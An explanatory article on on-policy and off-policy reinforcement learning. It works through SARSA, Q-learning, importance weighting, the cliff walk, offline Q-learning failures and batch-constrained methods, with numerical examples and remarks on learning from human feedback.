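# On-policy and off-policy learning of value functions, and what the difference means for learning safely from human feedback

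## Value functions, and whose behaviour the data record

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from the numerical rewards that follow its actions. Many of its methods estimate the value of an action, which is how much reward the agent can expect in the long run if it takes that action in a given situation. This value depends on what the agent does afterwards, so each estimate is for a particular way of behaving. An on-policy method estimates the value of the same behaviour that produced its data. An off-policy method estimates the value of one way of behaving from data produced by another, such as the behaviour of a person or an older version of the agent. Researchers developed the distinction in the late 1980s and the 1990s, on problems small enough for all the values to fit in a table, and developers of language models now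 use the same terms for their training data. The distinction matters for safety because people stop, correct and rate learning agents, and what an agent learns from that feedback depends partly on whose behaviour the data record and which behaviour's value the agent is estimating.

### A robot with two states

The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state, the information on which it bases its choices, is its battery charge, which is either high or low. In both states it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one. When the battery is low, it can also recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat during a search, someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it, and the reward is −3.

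The book leaves the other quantities as variables. Suppose that a spell of searching brings in 2 cans on average and a spell of waiting brings in 1. A search that starts on a high battery leaves it high half the time and low half the time. A search that starts on a low battery leaves it low half the time and otherwise ends in a rescue with no cans. The average reward for searching on a low battery is then half of 2 plus half of the −3 for a rescue, or −0.5. Recharging earns nothing and returns the battery to high.

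A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The sum of rewards along a trajectory is usually discounted, meaning that each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 times as much as the same reward now. The action value Qπ(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on.

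Action values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. The value of an action equals the reward it brings plus the discounted value of whatever the agent does next:

Qπ(s,a) = E[ r + γ Qπ(s′,a′) ], where the policy π picks a′

Here r is the reward, s′ the next state, a′ the next action, and E an average over everything left to chance. Suppose a careless robot always searches, and let H and L be the values of searching on a high and a low battery. The equation gives H = 2 + 0.9(½H + ½L) and L = −0.5 + 0.9(½H + ½L), so H = 8.75 and L = 6.25. If this robot waits just once on a high battery and then goes back to always searching, the value is 1 + 0.9 × 8.75 = 8.875, slightly more than for searching. Waiting is better given how the robot will behave later, because searching runs the battery down and the robot will then risk searching on a low one.

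A second Bellman equation describes the best that any policy can achieve. It replaces the action that π would pick with the best action available:

Q∗(s,a) = E[ r + γ maxᵦ Q∗(s′,b) ], where b runs over the actions open in s′

The can-collecting robot's optimal policy is to search when its battery is high and recharge when it is low. Under this policy, searching on a high battery is worth 13.79 and waiting is worth 13.41, so their order has reversed. The table gives all five action values for the careless robot, a robot that chooses its actions at random, and the optimal policy.

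| Battery and action | Always searches afterwards | Acts at random afterwards | Acts optimally afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, search | 8.75 | 11.24 | 13.79 |
| High, wait | 8.88 | 11.02 | 13.41 |
| Low, search | 6.25 | 8.74 | 11.29 |
| Low, wait | 6.63 | 9.47 | 12.17 |
| Low, recharge | 7.88 | 10.02 | 12.41 |

Whether it is better to search or to wait therefore depends on how the robot will behave next. The careless robot is an extreme case, but ordinary exploration can also change which action is better. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives a three-state problem in which one action is better by 75.8 to 74.9 for an agent that never explores. When the agent takes exploratory actions half the time, the other action becomes better, by 58.8 to 58.6, because the first leads to a state where a random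 choice can lose reward. These margins are tiny, though the paper notes that they can be larger in other environments.

### Two updates that differ in one term

Solving the Bellman equations directly requires knowing the probability of every outcome. A learning agent usually doesn't know these probabilities, so it has to learn from transitions it has seen, each recording that action a in state s brought reward r and led to state s′. Watkins (1989) introduced Q-learning for this purpose in a Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, and sketched a proof that it works. Watkins and Dayan (1992) gave the full proof in *Q-Learning*. Rummery and Niranjan (1994) then proposed a similar method, which they called Modified Connectionist Q-Learning, in a report on training neural networks to steer a simulated robot. The method is now known as SARSA, after the five items its update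 uses: state, action, reward, next state, and next action.

Both methods keep a table with one estimate Q(s,a) for each state and action, and after each transition they move one entry a little way towards a target:

SARSA: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Q-learning: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[ r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. The two rules differ only in the middle term. SARSA uses the estimate for a′, the action the agent took next, while Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state, whichever action the agent took. Both targets contain another estimate from the same table, which is called bootstrapping.

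Suppose the robot's current estimates are 10 for searching on a high battery and, on a low battery, 6 for searching, 7 for waiting and 9 for recharging. It searches on a high battery, finds 2 cans, drops to a low battery and searches again. SARSA uses the estimate for the action the robot took next, the risky second search, so its target is 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.4. With α = 0.1, the estimate for the first search falls from 10 to 9.74. Q-learning uses the highest estimate available on a low battery, which is the one for recharging, even though the robot didn't recharge. Its target is 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1, and the estimate for the first search rises from 10 to 10.01.

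This is why Q-learning can learn about a policy that nobody is following. The theory assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Once the robot has set out to search on a low battery, the odds of a flat battery are the same whether it chose the search by calculation, by tossing a coin or on an operator's order. Each transition is therefore usable evidence about the environment, however the action was chosen. For everything after that step, Q-learning uses its own table of estimates and takes the maximum, which is the value of the best action known so far. If the robot acts at random forever, Q-learning will still arrive at the values in the right-hand column of the table above, including 13.79 for searching on a high battery. SARSA will arrive at 11.24 from the same behaviour. Both numbers are correct, but 13.79 is the value of searching and then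 always taking the best action, which this robot will not do while it acts at random.

Off-policy learning can estimate the value of policies other than the optimal one. Expected SARSA, a variant of the update, replaces the middle term with an average of Q(s′,b) over the actions b, weighted by the policy being evaluated. Sutton and Barto point out that if this policy always takes the action with the highest estimate, the variant is exactly Q-learning. The choice of the next-action term thus determines which policy's value the table stores, and an engineer can choose a cautious policy or a person's policy as easily as the optimal one, provided that policy is known.

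### When the estimates settle on the right values

The proof by Watkins and Dayan covers an agent with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and one table entry for each state-action pair. It shows that the estimates converge to Q∗ with probability 1 under two main conditions. The data must include every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates for each pair must sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. A rate of 1/(n+1) on the nth visit qualifies. The sum ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, so an estimate can recover from any starting error, and the squares sum to less than 1, so the noise in single transitions averages out. A constant rate such as 0.1 does not qualify, and with random outcomes the estimates keep fluctuating around their targets.

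The requirement of endless visits is strong, but Watkins and Dayan argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy in such an environment under a weaker one. The proof does not otherwise restrict how the agent behaves. A transition can even start somewhere other than where the last one ended, which is useful for an agent that learns from scattered records of other people's actions.

SARSA learns the value of its own behaviour, so its estimates can become optimal only if its behaviour does. Singh and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to Q∗ if the agent keeps trying every action in every state while the share of exploratory choices falls to zero. It can do this by choosing at random with probability c/n on its nth visit to a state, for some c between 0 and 1, and otherwise taking the action with the highest estimate. For a class of rules under which exploration never fades,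 including random choice at a fixed rate, they prove convergence to a different optimum, which is the best the agent can do given that it will always explore in that way. Which optimum is preferable depends on whether exploration will eventually stop.

All of this holds when the values are stored in a table. With other representations, such as neural networks, Q-learning can fail to converge even when the data satisfy every condition above.

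### Off-policy does not mean offline

The behaviour policy is the policy that produced the data. It may belong to the agent as it is now, an earlier version of it, another program or a person. The target policy is the policy whose value the agent is learning. Learning is on-policy when the two policies are the same and off-policy when they differ. Learning is offline when the agent has only a fixed dataset, with no new data arriving during training. The behaviour policy, the target policy and whether new data arrive can vary separately, though discussions of these methods often conflate them.

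A robot that runs Q-learning while it works, occasionally taking a random action, is learning online and off-policy. It is online because the robot keeps gathering new data, and off-policy because the policy it evaluates never acts at random. Now suppose a human operator drove the robot for a month and only the log remains. Q-learning on that log is offline and off-policy. Applying the SARSA update to the log, with the operator's own next action as a′, instead estimates the expected return from acting as the operator did. This is offline but on-policy, because the operator's policy is both the behaviour policy and the target policy.

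An agent that is still acting can correct errors that it could not correct from a fixed log. If it overrates an action, it will tend to choose that action, see the result and correct the estimate. Watkins and Dayan touch on the limits of fixed data near the end of their paper. Their proof represents experience as a deck of cards, with one transition on each card, and they observe that an agent with a good memory can put old cards back and use them again. If it does so endlessly, it finds the optimal actions for the sample it observed, which may not be optimal in the environment itself.

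The robot example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the operator's log contains only four searches on a low battery and none ended in a rescue, which has a 1 in 16 chance. In the log, searching on a low battery always yields 2 cans and leaves the battery low. Q-learning on these records will settle on a value of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 for that action, while the true optimal value is 11.29. Further passes through the log will only bring the estimate closer to 20. A robot that learned online would soon need rescuing, and that experience would lower its estimate.

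Researchers use "on-policy" and "off-policy" in slightly different ways. Singh and colleagues call an algorithm off-policy if its update rule may use hypothetical actions, other than those the agent executed. Sutton and Barto call it off-policy if the policy being learned about differs from the one that generates the behaviour. The definitions agree for most purposes. But if an agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, its next action is the same one that Q-learning's maximum selects, so SARSA and Q-learning become the same rule and the distinction loses its meaning. In work on language models, "on-policy" generally means that the model trains on responses sampled from its current version.

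### Reweighting another policy's data

If an agent averages the total rewards of trajectories produced by another policy, it estimates the value of that policy rather than the target policy. Q-learning avoids this problem by looking only one step ahead. Importance weighting corrects for it by multiplying each trajectory's total reward by the probability of its actions under the target policy divided by their probability under the behaviour policy. The environment's transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, so the weights depend only on the two policies.

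For a single choice on a high battery, counting only the immediate reward, searching earns 2 and waiting earns 1. The data come from a robot that searches half the time and waits half the time, so its average reward is 1.5. The target policy searches with probability 0.9 and waits with probability 0.1. Each search in the data therefore has weight 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each wait has weight 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted average is ½ × 1.8 × 2 + ½ × 0.2 × 1 = 1.9, which is what the target policy would earn on average. This method requires coverage, meaning that the behaviour policy must have some chance of taking any action the target policy might take. If the robot in the data never searched, there would be no searches to reweight.

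The weights multiply over a longer trajectory. If both robots keep the same probabilities in both states for ten choices, a trajectory with five searches and five waits, the most common kind in the data, has weight 1.8⁵ × 0.2⁵, or about 0.006. A trajectory of ten searches has weight 357 and occurs about once in a thousand. The average weight is still 1, but the estimate now depends heavily on a few rare trajectories. The average squared weight is ½ × 1.8² + ½ × 0.2² = 1.64 for one choice, and 1.64 to the power T for T independent choices. Subtracting 1 gives a variance of 0.64 for one choice, about 140 for ten and nearly 20,000 for twenty. The variance grows more slowly when the policies are more alike, but it still compounds for as long as they differ.

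Sutton and Barto give an example where the variance is infinite. An agent has one state and two actions. "Right" ends the episode with no reward. "Left" has a one-in-ten chance of ending it with a reward of 1, and otherwise returns the agent to the same state. The target policy always goes left, so its true value is 1. The data come from an agent that picks left or right with equal chance, so each step left doubles the trajectory's weight. Longer sequences of lefts are rarer, but the squares of their weights grow faster than their probabilities shrink. In ten runs of the experiment, the estimates had still not settled on 1 after millions of episodes.

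Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories is a partial remedy. It introduces a bias that disappears as data accumulate, but it usually cuts the variance sharply. In the example with left and right, it gives exactly 1 from the first episode that ends with a left. Short trajectories cause much less trouble. When Sutton and Barto estimated the value of a blackjack hand from random play, both methods came close to the true figure after 1,000 episodes, because a hand lasts only a few cards.

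### Feedback from people

So far the reward has come from the environment, as when a can drops into the bin. For many tasks nobody can write down a suitable reward, and people have to supply some or all of the signal. With approval, a person judges a single action, often as the agent takes or proposes it. With comparison, the person sees two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. Ratings are scores, for example from one to five for a whole conversation. With interruption, the operator stops the agent or makes it do something else. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy with another, which alters the behaviour policy but need not alter the reward. Since people cannot judge every action of an agent that takes millions of them, developers often train a reward model, which learns from a limited set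 of human judgements, commonly comparisons, to predict which behaviour people prefer. The agent then trains on these predictions as its reward. The behaviour that people judged came from some particular policy, so the reward model's data also have a behaviour policy, and its predictions have the most support for behaviour close to what the judges saw.

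## The cliff walk: two algorithms learn different routes

Sutton and Barto's textbook compares SARSA and Q-learning on a small grid with a cliff along the bottom. In Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, a standard software implementation, the grid has four rows of twelve squares. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are the cliff. It can move up, down, left or right. Each move earns a reward of −1, except that a step into the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal, and rewards are not discounted.

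The shortest route goes up one square, right eleven and down one, passing directly beside the cliff. It takes 13 moves, so the total reward is −13. A route one row further back takes 15 moves, and a route along the top row takes 17. The agent always moves in the direction it chooses, so an agent that makes no mistakes can take the shortest route every time without falling.

In the book's experiment, the agents make mistakes because they have to explore. Both are ε-greedy, meaning that with probability ε (here 0.1) they pick one of the four actions at random, and otherwise they take the action with the highest estimated value. Q-learning learns the values of the route along the edge, while SARSA learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. The book gives the rewards only as a chart of 500 episodes, in which SARSA levels off at roughly −25 per episode and Q-learning at roughly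 −50. Course material from McGill University (2026) reproduces an earlier version of the chart. According to its caption, the results come from a single run and were smoothed. The curves are therefore weak evidence on their own, but the grid is small enough to check them by calculation.

### What a random move costs beside the cliff

With four actions and ε = 0.1, the agent makes each particular wrong move with probability 0.1/4, or 2.5%. On the ten squares beside the cliff, a wrong move downwards is a fall. The chance of passing all ten safely is 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%, so the chance of a fall is about 22%. Each fall carries a penalty of 100, so the expected loss is about 22, before counting the moves needed to walk the route again. Moving one row back adds only two steps to the route. From there, the agent falls only if it makes two wrong moves downwards in succession, which has a chance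 of about 1 in 1,600 at each square.

Solving the Bellman equation for each route, with all the random moves included, gives the averages in the last column.

| Route | Total reward with no random moves | Average with 10% random moves |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the cliff | −13 | −46 to −52 |
| One row back | −15 | about −21 |
| Top row | −17 | about −22 |

The range for the edge route depends on whether an agent that strays upwards returns to the edge at once or continues along the higher row. All three averages include a risk at the start, where a random step to the right also causes a fall. The figures agree reasonably well with the chart. The averages for the two upper routes are so close that noise in the estimates could decide which one SARSA takes.

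SARSA's estimates account for the agent's own exploratory mistakes. When the agent steps right along the edge and then happens to step off, the large loss lowers the estimate for the step right. Q-learning updates the same estimate using the best action available in the next square, which is never the step off the cliff. A fall lowers its estimate for moving down from that square but doesn't change its estimates for moving along the edge. After a thousand falls, Q-learning will still value the edge route at −13. This is the correct value for an agent that always takes the best action, but during training the agent still explores and sometimes falls.

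Q-learning can perform worse during training as its learned route improves. Van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues suggest in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa* that it first learns a detour further from the cliff and then gradually shortens it. The shorter route is better for an agent that doesn't explore, but it is worse during training because exploratory steps near the cliff can send the agent over the edge.

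### Is on-policy learning safer?

SARSA falls much less often than Q-learning in this experiment, but its advantage depends on the exploration rate, so the cliff walk doesn't show that on-policy learning is safer in general. Falls from the edge route reduce the return by roughly 10 × ε/4 × 100, or 250ε, per episode, while the detour reduces it by 2. Once ε drops below about 0.8%, the edge route is better even for an agent that still explores, and SARSA will eventually learn to take it. If ε falls gradually to zero, both methods end up on the edge route.

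*Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) compares a fixed exploration rate of 10% with one that falls as the agent revisits each square. Q-learning and all the variants tested earned more reward with the falling rate, and the differences between them almost vanished.

Developers can also turn exploration off abruptly. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes this as a frequent practice with Q-learning, where the agent makes random moves during training but none during evaluation. In the cliff walk, the Q-learning agent then scores −13 every time and never falls. The SARSA agent never falls either, but it scores two or four points lower per episode because of its detour. SARSA was safer while it was learning, but once exploration stops, its policy is slower and no safer.

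*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) notes that it is common to keep ε fixed so that the agent keeps exploring. In that case, SARSA's estimates describe how the agent actually behaves, and Q-learning's route averages around −50 per episode instead of the −13 it would get without exploration.

Random moves can also come from the environment. Gymnasium offers a slippery version of the grid, in which the agent sometimes moves at right angles to the direction it chose. Q-learning ignores only the randomness in the agent's own later choices. It can account for slips because they appear in the transitions it learns from. If 2.5% of attempted steps to the right end in the cliff, the value of stepping right includes those falls, and Q-learning also learns to take the detour.

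If the floor becomes slippery only after training, neither method has any data about it. SARSA's detour might still help, but only because its exploratory moves happened to resemble the slips. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested two neural-network agents on such a change: A2C, an on-policy method, and Rainbow, an off-policy relative of Q-learning. Both trained for a million steps on a grid with a bridge across a lake of lava, and were then tested on a grid where the bridge had moved by one square. A2C scored −78.5 on average and Rainbow −72.5. Both behaved erratically, sometimes running straight at the lava. Learning on-policy gave A2C no visible protection against the change.

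On-policy learning also gave no protection at the start of training. On another grid, an island surrounded by water that would break the robot, both agents learned to reach the goal, but only after entering the water more than 100 times. The agents could observe their distance from the water, but neither algorithm was built to use it as a safety limit. An on-policy method that starts with no knowledge of a hazard learns the penalty by running into it, so SARSA has to fall off the cliff before it learns to keep away.

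The same work contains a good example in support of the slogan. An agent on its way to a gold coin worth 50 can stop to drink whisky, which brings a reward of 5 but raises its exploration rate to 0.9. It then moves mostly at random, losing 1 with each step. Leike and colleagues ran Rainbow with its usual Q-learning update and with a SARSA update. The Q-learning version drank the whisky because it estimated values as if it would walk straight to the gold afterwards, and it earned less than the SARSA version, which avoided the whisky.

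This result depended on how many steps of actual rewards Rainbow added up before using an estimate for the rest. With three steps, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky too. Those rewards reflected what the drunken agent did, which made the method partly on-policy. The comparison therefore used one-step updates.

### Expected SARSA and the choice of target policy

Written out in full, the Expected SARSA update averages over the possible next actions where SARSA uses the one taken:

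Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[ r + γ Σᵦ π(b|s′) Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a) ]

Sutton and Barto credit the method to John (1994), in *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal*, which presented it as a form of Q-learning.

Suppose the table already holds the values for an agent that always acts optimally, and the agent steps right onto the first square beside the cliff. From that square, moving right is worth −11, moving up or left −13, and moving down −113, which is 100 for the fall and 13 for the walk from the start. Q-learning takes the best of these values and subtracts 1 for the step just taken, so its target is −12. SARSA's target is usually −12 too, but it is −14 if the next move is up or left and −114 if the agent steps off the cliff. Expected SARSA with 10% exploration weights the four values by the probability of each move, so its target is always −1 + 0.925 × (−11) + 0.025 × (−13 − 13 − 113), or −14.65.

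SARSA's targets have the same average, but they jump between −12 and −114. Van Seijen and colleagues show that Expected SARSA's updates have no variance in a deterministic environment, and that its learning rate can be as high as 1. On the cliff walk, plain SARSA does well in the long run only with a small learning rate, so it learns slowly at first.

The weights in the average do not have to match the agent's current behaviour. If they allow for 2% random moves, the target in the example is −12.53, and if they allow for none it is −12, the same as for Q-learning. A developer who trains an agent with 10% exploration but expects 2% in use can therefore learn values for 2%. At that rate, the penalty for falling from the edge averages about 5 per episode, so the detour is still worth its two extra steps. At 0.5%, the average penalty is about 1.25 and the edge route is better. Both cases are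 off-policy, so off-policy learning can produce either a cautious route or a direct one.

*Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (Shani, Efroni and Mannor, 2018) studies agents that learn the best policy for a fixed amount of exploration. One method is Expected SARSA with a constant exploration rate. Another keeps Q-learning's update but, when a random move replaces the agent's choice, stores the chosen action instead of the executed one. Q-learning then accounts for exploration as if it were randomness in the environment, like a slippery floor.

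If a policy is the best one for an ε-greedy agent, reducing the agent's random moves after training provably will not lower the policy's expected reward. For example, the route one row back from the cliff improves from about −21 to −15 when the random moves are removed. It is still not the best route for an agent without exploration, which would do better on the edge.

The guarantee fails for some other kinds of noise, including the Gaussian noise that developers often add to continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint. Suppose an agent with a shaky aim throws at two targets close together. Aiming between them may give it the most hits, but once the shaking stops, every throw will miss. In the six simulated movement tasks that Shani and colleagues tried, removing the noise still improved the results of both methods.

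The guarantee also assumes that the environment doesn't react to the agent's past choices in ways the agent cannot observe. In one room of the gridworlds that Leike and colleagues built, an opponent predicts which of two boxes the agent will open and puts the reward in the other. Rainbow learned to walk into a wall until an exploratory move sent it left or right, which made its choice hard to predict. This strategy stopped working well as the exploration rate fell to 1%.

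An agent that plans for its own mistakes can also become too cautious to reach its goal. Shani and colleagues built a version of the cliff walk with a narrow passage between the start and the goal, and small rewards near the start. Finding the goal took a lot of exploration, so they set the exploration rate at 30%. An agent that will always explore that much does best by staying on the near side of the passage. When they used their knowledge of where mistakes were harmful to cut exploration to 10% in and around the passage, the agents that accounted for exploration improved, but ordinary Q-learning did not.

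Learning values for a higher exploration rate than the one used in testing can still improve results when training time is limited. On five Atari games, the researchers trained agents with 1% random moves and tested them with 0.1%. The method that stored chosen actions beat a standard Q-learning network in four of the five games. It averaged 12,846 against 9,049 in Riverraid but was slightly behind in Breakout, with 392 against 402. The Expected SARSA version showed little consistent advantage. The researchers had picked games in which a wrong move can end the episode suddenly, and they argue that an agent that keeps failing early gathers less of the experience it needs to find the optimal policy. Q-learning's guarantee of optimal values assumes a table and unlimited data, so it doesn't cover these agents, which used neural networks and limited training.

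A value estimate therefore predicts the return an agent will get if it behaves in a particular way. Before relying on one, a developer has to ask whether the agent will behave that way in use, and whether anything else, such as leftover exploration or an operator who takes over the controls, will choose some of its actions. Q-learning predicts a return of −13 from the start of the cliff walk. The agent will score exactly that if exploration is off, but with the same table of values it will average about −50 if exploration is still 10%.

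## Q-learning from a fixed dataset

Q-learning's convergence proof requires a table of estimates and data that keep covering every state and action. Few practical problems allow either. A robot with a camera will rarely receive the same image twice, so developers replace the table with function approximation, in which a model, usually a neural network, computes every estimate from one shared set of parameters. Updating one estimate then changes others, including estimates for actions absent from the data. Developers also often want to train on existing records, because an agent that explores in a hospital or on a road can do harm. Q-learning can use these records no matter who produced them, but with function approximation and a fixed dataset its estimates can be badly wrong.

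### How estimates can grow without limit

Suppose a model has a single parameter, w, and estimates the value of one state as w and of a second as 2w. The first state always leads to the second, and all rewards are zero. Both true values are therefore zero, so the model is exactly right when w = 0.

If w starts at 10, the two estimates are 10 and 20. With γ = 0.9, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is 8 more than its estimate. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the update raises w by 0.8, to 10.8. This also raises the second estimate, to 21.6, so the next target is 19.44 and the gap has widened from 8 to 8.64. In general, each update to the first state does the following:

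w ← w + α(γ × 2w − w) = [1 + α(2γ − 1)] w

Here the factor is 1.08, so w doubles in about nine updates and is more than 2,000 times its starting value after 100. A smaller learning rate slows the growth but doesn't stop it, and w grows whenever γ is greater than ½. In a table, both entries would also have been wrong, but the second state's would have stayed at 20 and the first state's would have settled at 18.

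On-policy data restrain the growth because an agent that reaches the second state must also act there. Suppose it stays in the second state for nine steps and the episode ends on the tenth. On each of the nine steps, the target is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which is below the estimate of 2w. The update lowers w by α × 0.2w × 2, or 4%, where the final 2 is included because the estimate changes twice as fast as w. The last step has a target of zero and lowers w by 40%. The whole episode multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.96⁹ × 0.6, or about 0.45, so w quickly approaches zero over repeated episodes.

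Off-policy data can lack these restraining updates. The log may contain few records from the second state, or the person who produced it may have taken actions there that the target policy never takes, so importance weighting multiplies those updates by zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) points out that w can diverge even when both states receive equally many updates. In this example, one step of staying for each arrival multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.96, or about 1.04.

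A model with more parameters can fail in the same way. Baird's 1995 counterexample has seven states, two actions and eight parameters. The true values are all zero, and the parameters are more than enough to represent them. The behaviour policy visits the seven states equally often, while the target policy would go to the seventh state and stay there. The parameters grow without limit at any constant learning rate, but they converge if the updates follow the target policy's visits instead.

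Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the deadly triad. The convergence guarantee for on-policy data covers only linear models, in which each estimate is a weighted sum of features of the state. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, notes that on-policy training can diverge too.

Neural networks trained by Q-learning have nevertheless learned to play many Atari games, so van Hasselt and colleagues measured how often the triad causes trouble. They trained variants of the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learns from samples of its stored recent transitions. They ran each of 336 combinations of settings three times on each of 57 games. Since rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, no true value could exceed 100. With the plain Q-learning target, estimates exceeded 100 in 61% of runs. They did so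 in 94% of runs when the target contained one actual reward before the bootstrapped estimate, and in 21% when it contained ten.

No estimate in these experiments became infinite, but many climbed above a million before falling back below 100. If the model in the two-state example has a second adjustable parameter, its estimates also climb at first and then return to zero. Computing the targets with an older copy of the network, called a target network, made runaway estimates much rarer. Agents with unrealistic estimates generally scored worse, even though they were still collecting new data.

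### Why the maximum favours untried actions

Q-learning has another source of error, even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose a state offers ten actions, all with a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Q-learning takes the highest estimate, which averages about 1.54 rather than the true value of 0.

Bootstrapping passes this error on to earlier states. If every state has ten such actions and all rewards are zero, the first round of updates produces targets that average 0.9 × 1.54, or about 1.4. In the next round, the estimates are already 1.4 too high and the maximum adds another 1.54, so the targets average 0.9 × (1.4 + 1.54), or about 2.6. The bias b stops growing when b = 0.9(b + 1.54), which gives b ≈ 13.9, even though every true value is zero. This calculation assumes that the random errors stay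 the same size. With a table and a steady supply of new data, they would average out.

Double Q-learning reduces the bias by choosing the action with one set of estimates and taking its value from another. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the chosen action's value averages 0 in this example. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that double Q-learning with a target network produced unrealistic values in only about 10% of runs.

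With a fixed dataset, errors in the value estimates are uneven: small for actions that the data cover well, but potentially large for actions that nobody tried. This is a problem because the agent chooses the action with the highest estimate. A bias that raised every estimate equally would do little harm, since it wouldn't change which one is highest. In some of the runs, the values were around 1,000 and the agent still played reasonably well.

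Suppose the can-collecting robot's log comes from a careful operator who always searched on a high battery and always recharged on a low one, so the log contains no search on a low battery and no rescue. Suppose also that the model uses a single estimate, x, for the value of searching in either state. Each search finds 2 cans on average and leaves the battery high or low. The model values both states at x, because searching looks better than recharging, so the estimate settles where x = 2 + 0.9x, at 20. A robot that acts on this estimate will search on a low battery too. Its estimated return from a high battery is 20, but it will get 8.75, the value for the careless robot. If it had copied the operator, it would have got 13.79.

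The log has no evidence of the danger because the operator was cautious. Logs from competent people are likely to have such gaps, since they contain few examples of the mistakes those people avoid.

### Learners that fail on good data

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, used the term extrapolation error for unrealistic value estimates for actions missing from the data, and tested for it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, an off-policy method for continuous actions in which one network estimates values and another learns to choose the action with the highest estimate. Such methods normally train mostly on data from recent versions of the same agent, but the researchers trained new agents on data from other agents.

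"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" (Fujimoto et al., 2019) tests how well an agent learns from another agent's data, using three datasets. The first contains everything recorded by an agent that trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise in its actions. For the second, two agents trained at the same time on the same growing set of transitions, but only one of them acted. The third contains a million transitions from an agent that had already been trained. In all three cases, the agent that learned from another's data did much worse than the one that produced it, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. In the second case, the gap was large in every trial, although both agents used the same algorithm and the same data.

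The expert data were hard to learn from because they contained little except good actions. The new agent soon came to prefer actions that the expert hadn't taken, its value estimates grew rapidly, and it failed to learn the task.

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) examines the second arrangement in more detail. Its design comes from a 1963 psychology experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only one controlled its own movements, and only that one developed normal vision. In the computer version, an active and a passive network start from different random parameters and train on the same batches of transitions in the same order, but only the active network chooses actions during training. The experiment covered 57 Atari games, with 200 million steps of experience in the standard set-up.

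The passive agent generally failed to learn from data that were sufficient for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two agents' choices of best action differed in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network heavily overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew as training went on. This happened even though both agents used double Q-learning, which is meant to reduce overestimation.

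To see how much of this came from bootstrapping, the researchers trained the passive network on the same sequence of targets as the active network. The overestimation disappeared, but the gap in performance shrank only slightly, and the passive agent still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping therefore amplified the errors but was not their main cause.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers copied a trained agent's network, froze the original while it kept playing, and trained the copy on the resulting data. The copy began with a good policy and learned from data which that same policy generated, yet its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. The collapse also occurred when they replaced Q-learning with SARSA, and even when they trained the copy to predict the actual returns without bootstrapping.

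These last two tests are on-policy, and the network's estimates were accurate for the actions in the data. But when the agent acted on those estimates, it took the action with the highest value, and the values of some rarely tried actions were far too high. SARSA on a fixed log can therefore give a sound estimate of how well the operator's policy performs and still be a poor guide to choosing different actions.

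When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap narrowed substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. Having the active agent move randomly more often also helped, because the data then included more kinds of action. Making the environment more random had no substantial effect. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse.

Q-learning may work better on larger fixed datasets. Ostrovski and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work in which agents learned well offline from all 200 million transitions of a training run. Their own agents sampled from the most recent million transitions, and storing more slowed the decline in performance but mostly did not prevent it. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed dataset unless something else restrains it.

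### Staying near the data

One such restraint limits the maximum in Q-learning's target to actions that appear in the data. In batch-constrained Q-learning, which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced, the target for a table is:

r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′,b), where b runs only over the actions recorded in s′

In the careful operator's log, recharging is the only action recorded on a low battery. The estimates are 13.79 for searching on a high battery and 12.41 for recharging on a low one. These are the optimal values, and the robot does what the operator did. The method can also improve on the operator by combining the good start of one trajectory with the good end of another, if the two pass through a common state. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that when the outcome of every action is certain and the data consist of complete trajectories, the learned policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy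 from any state in the data.

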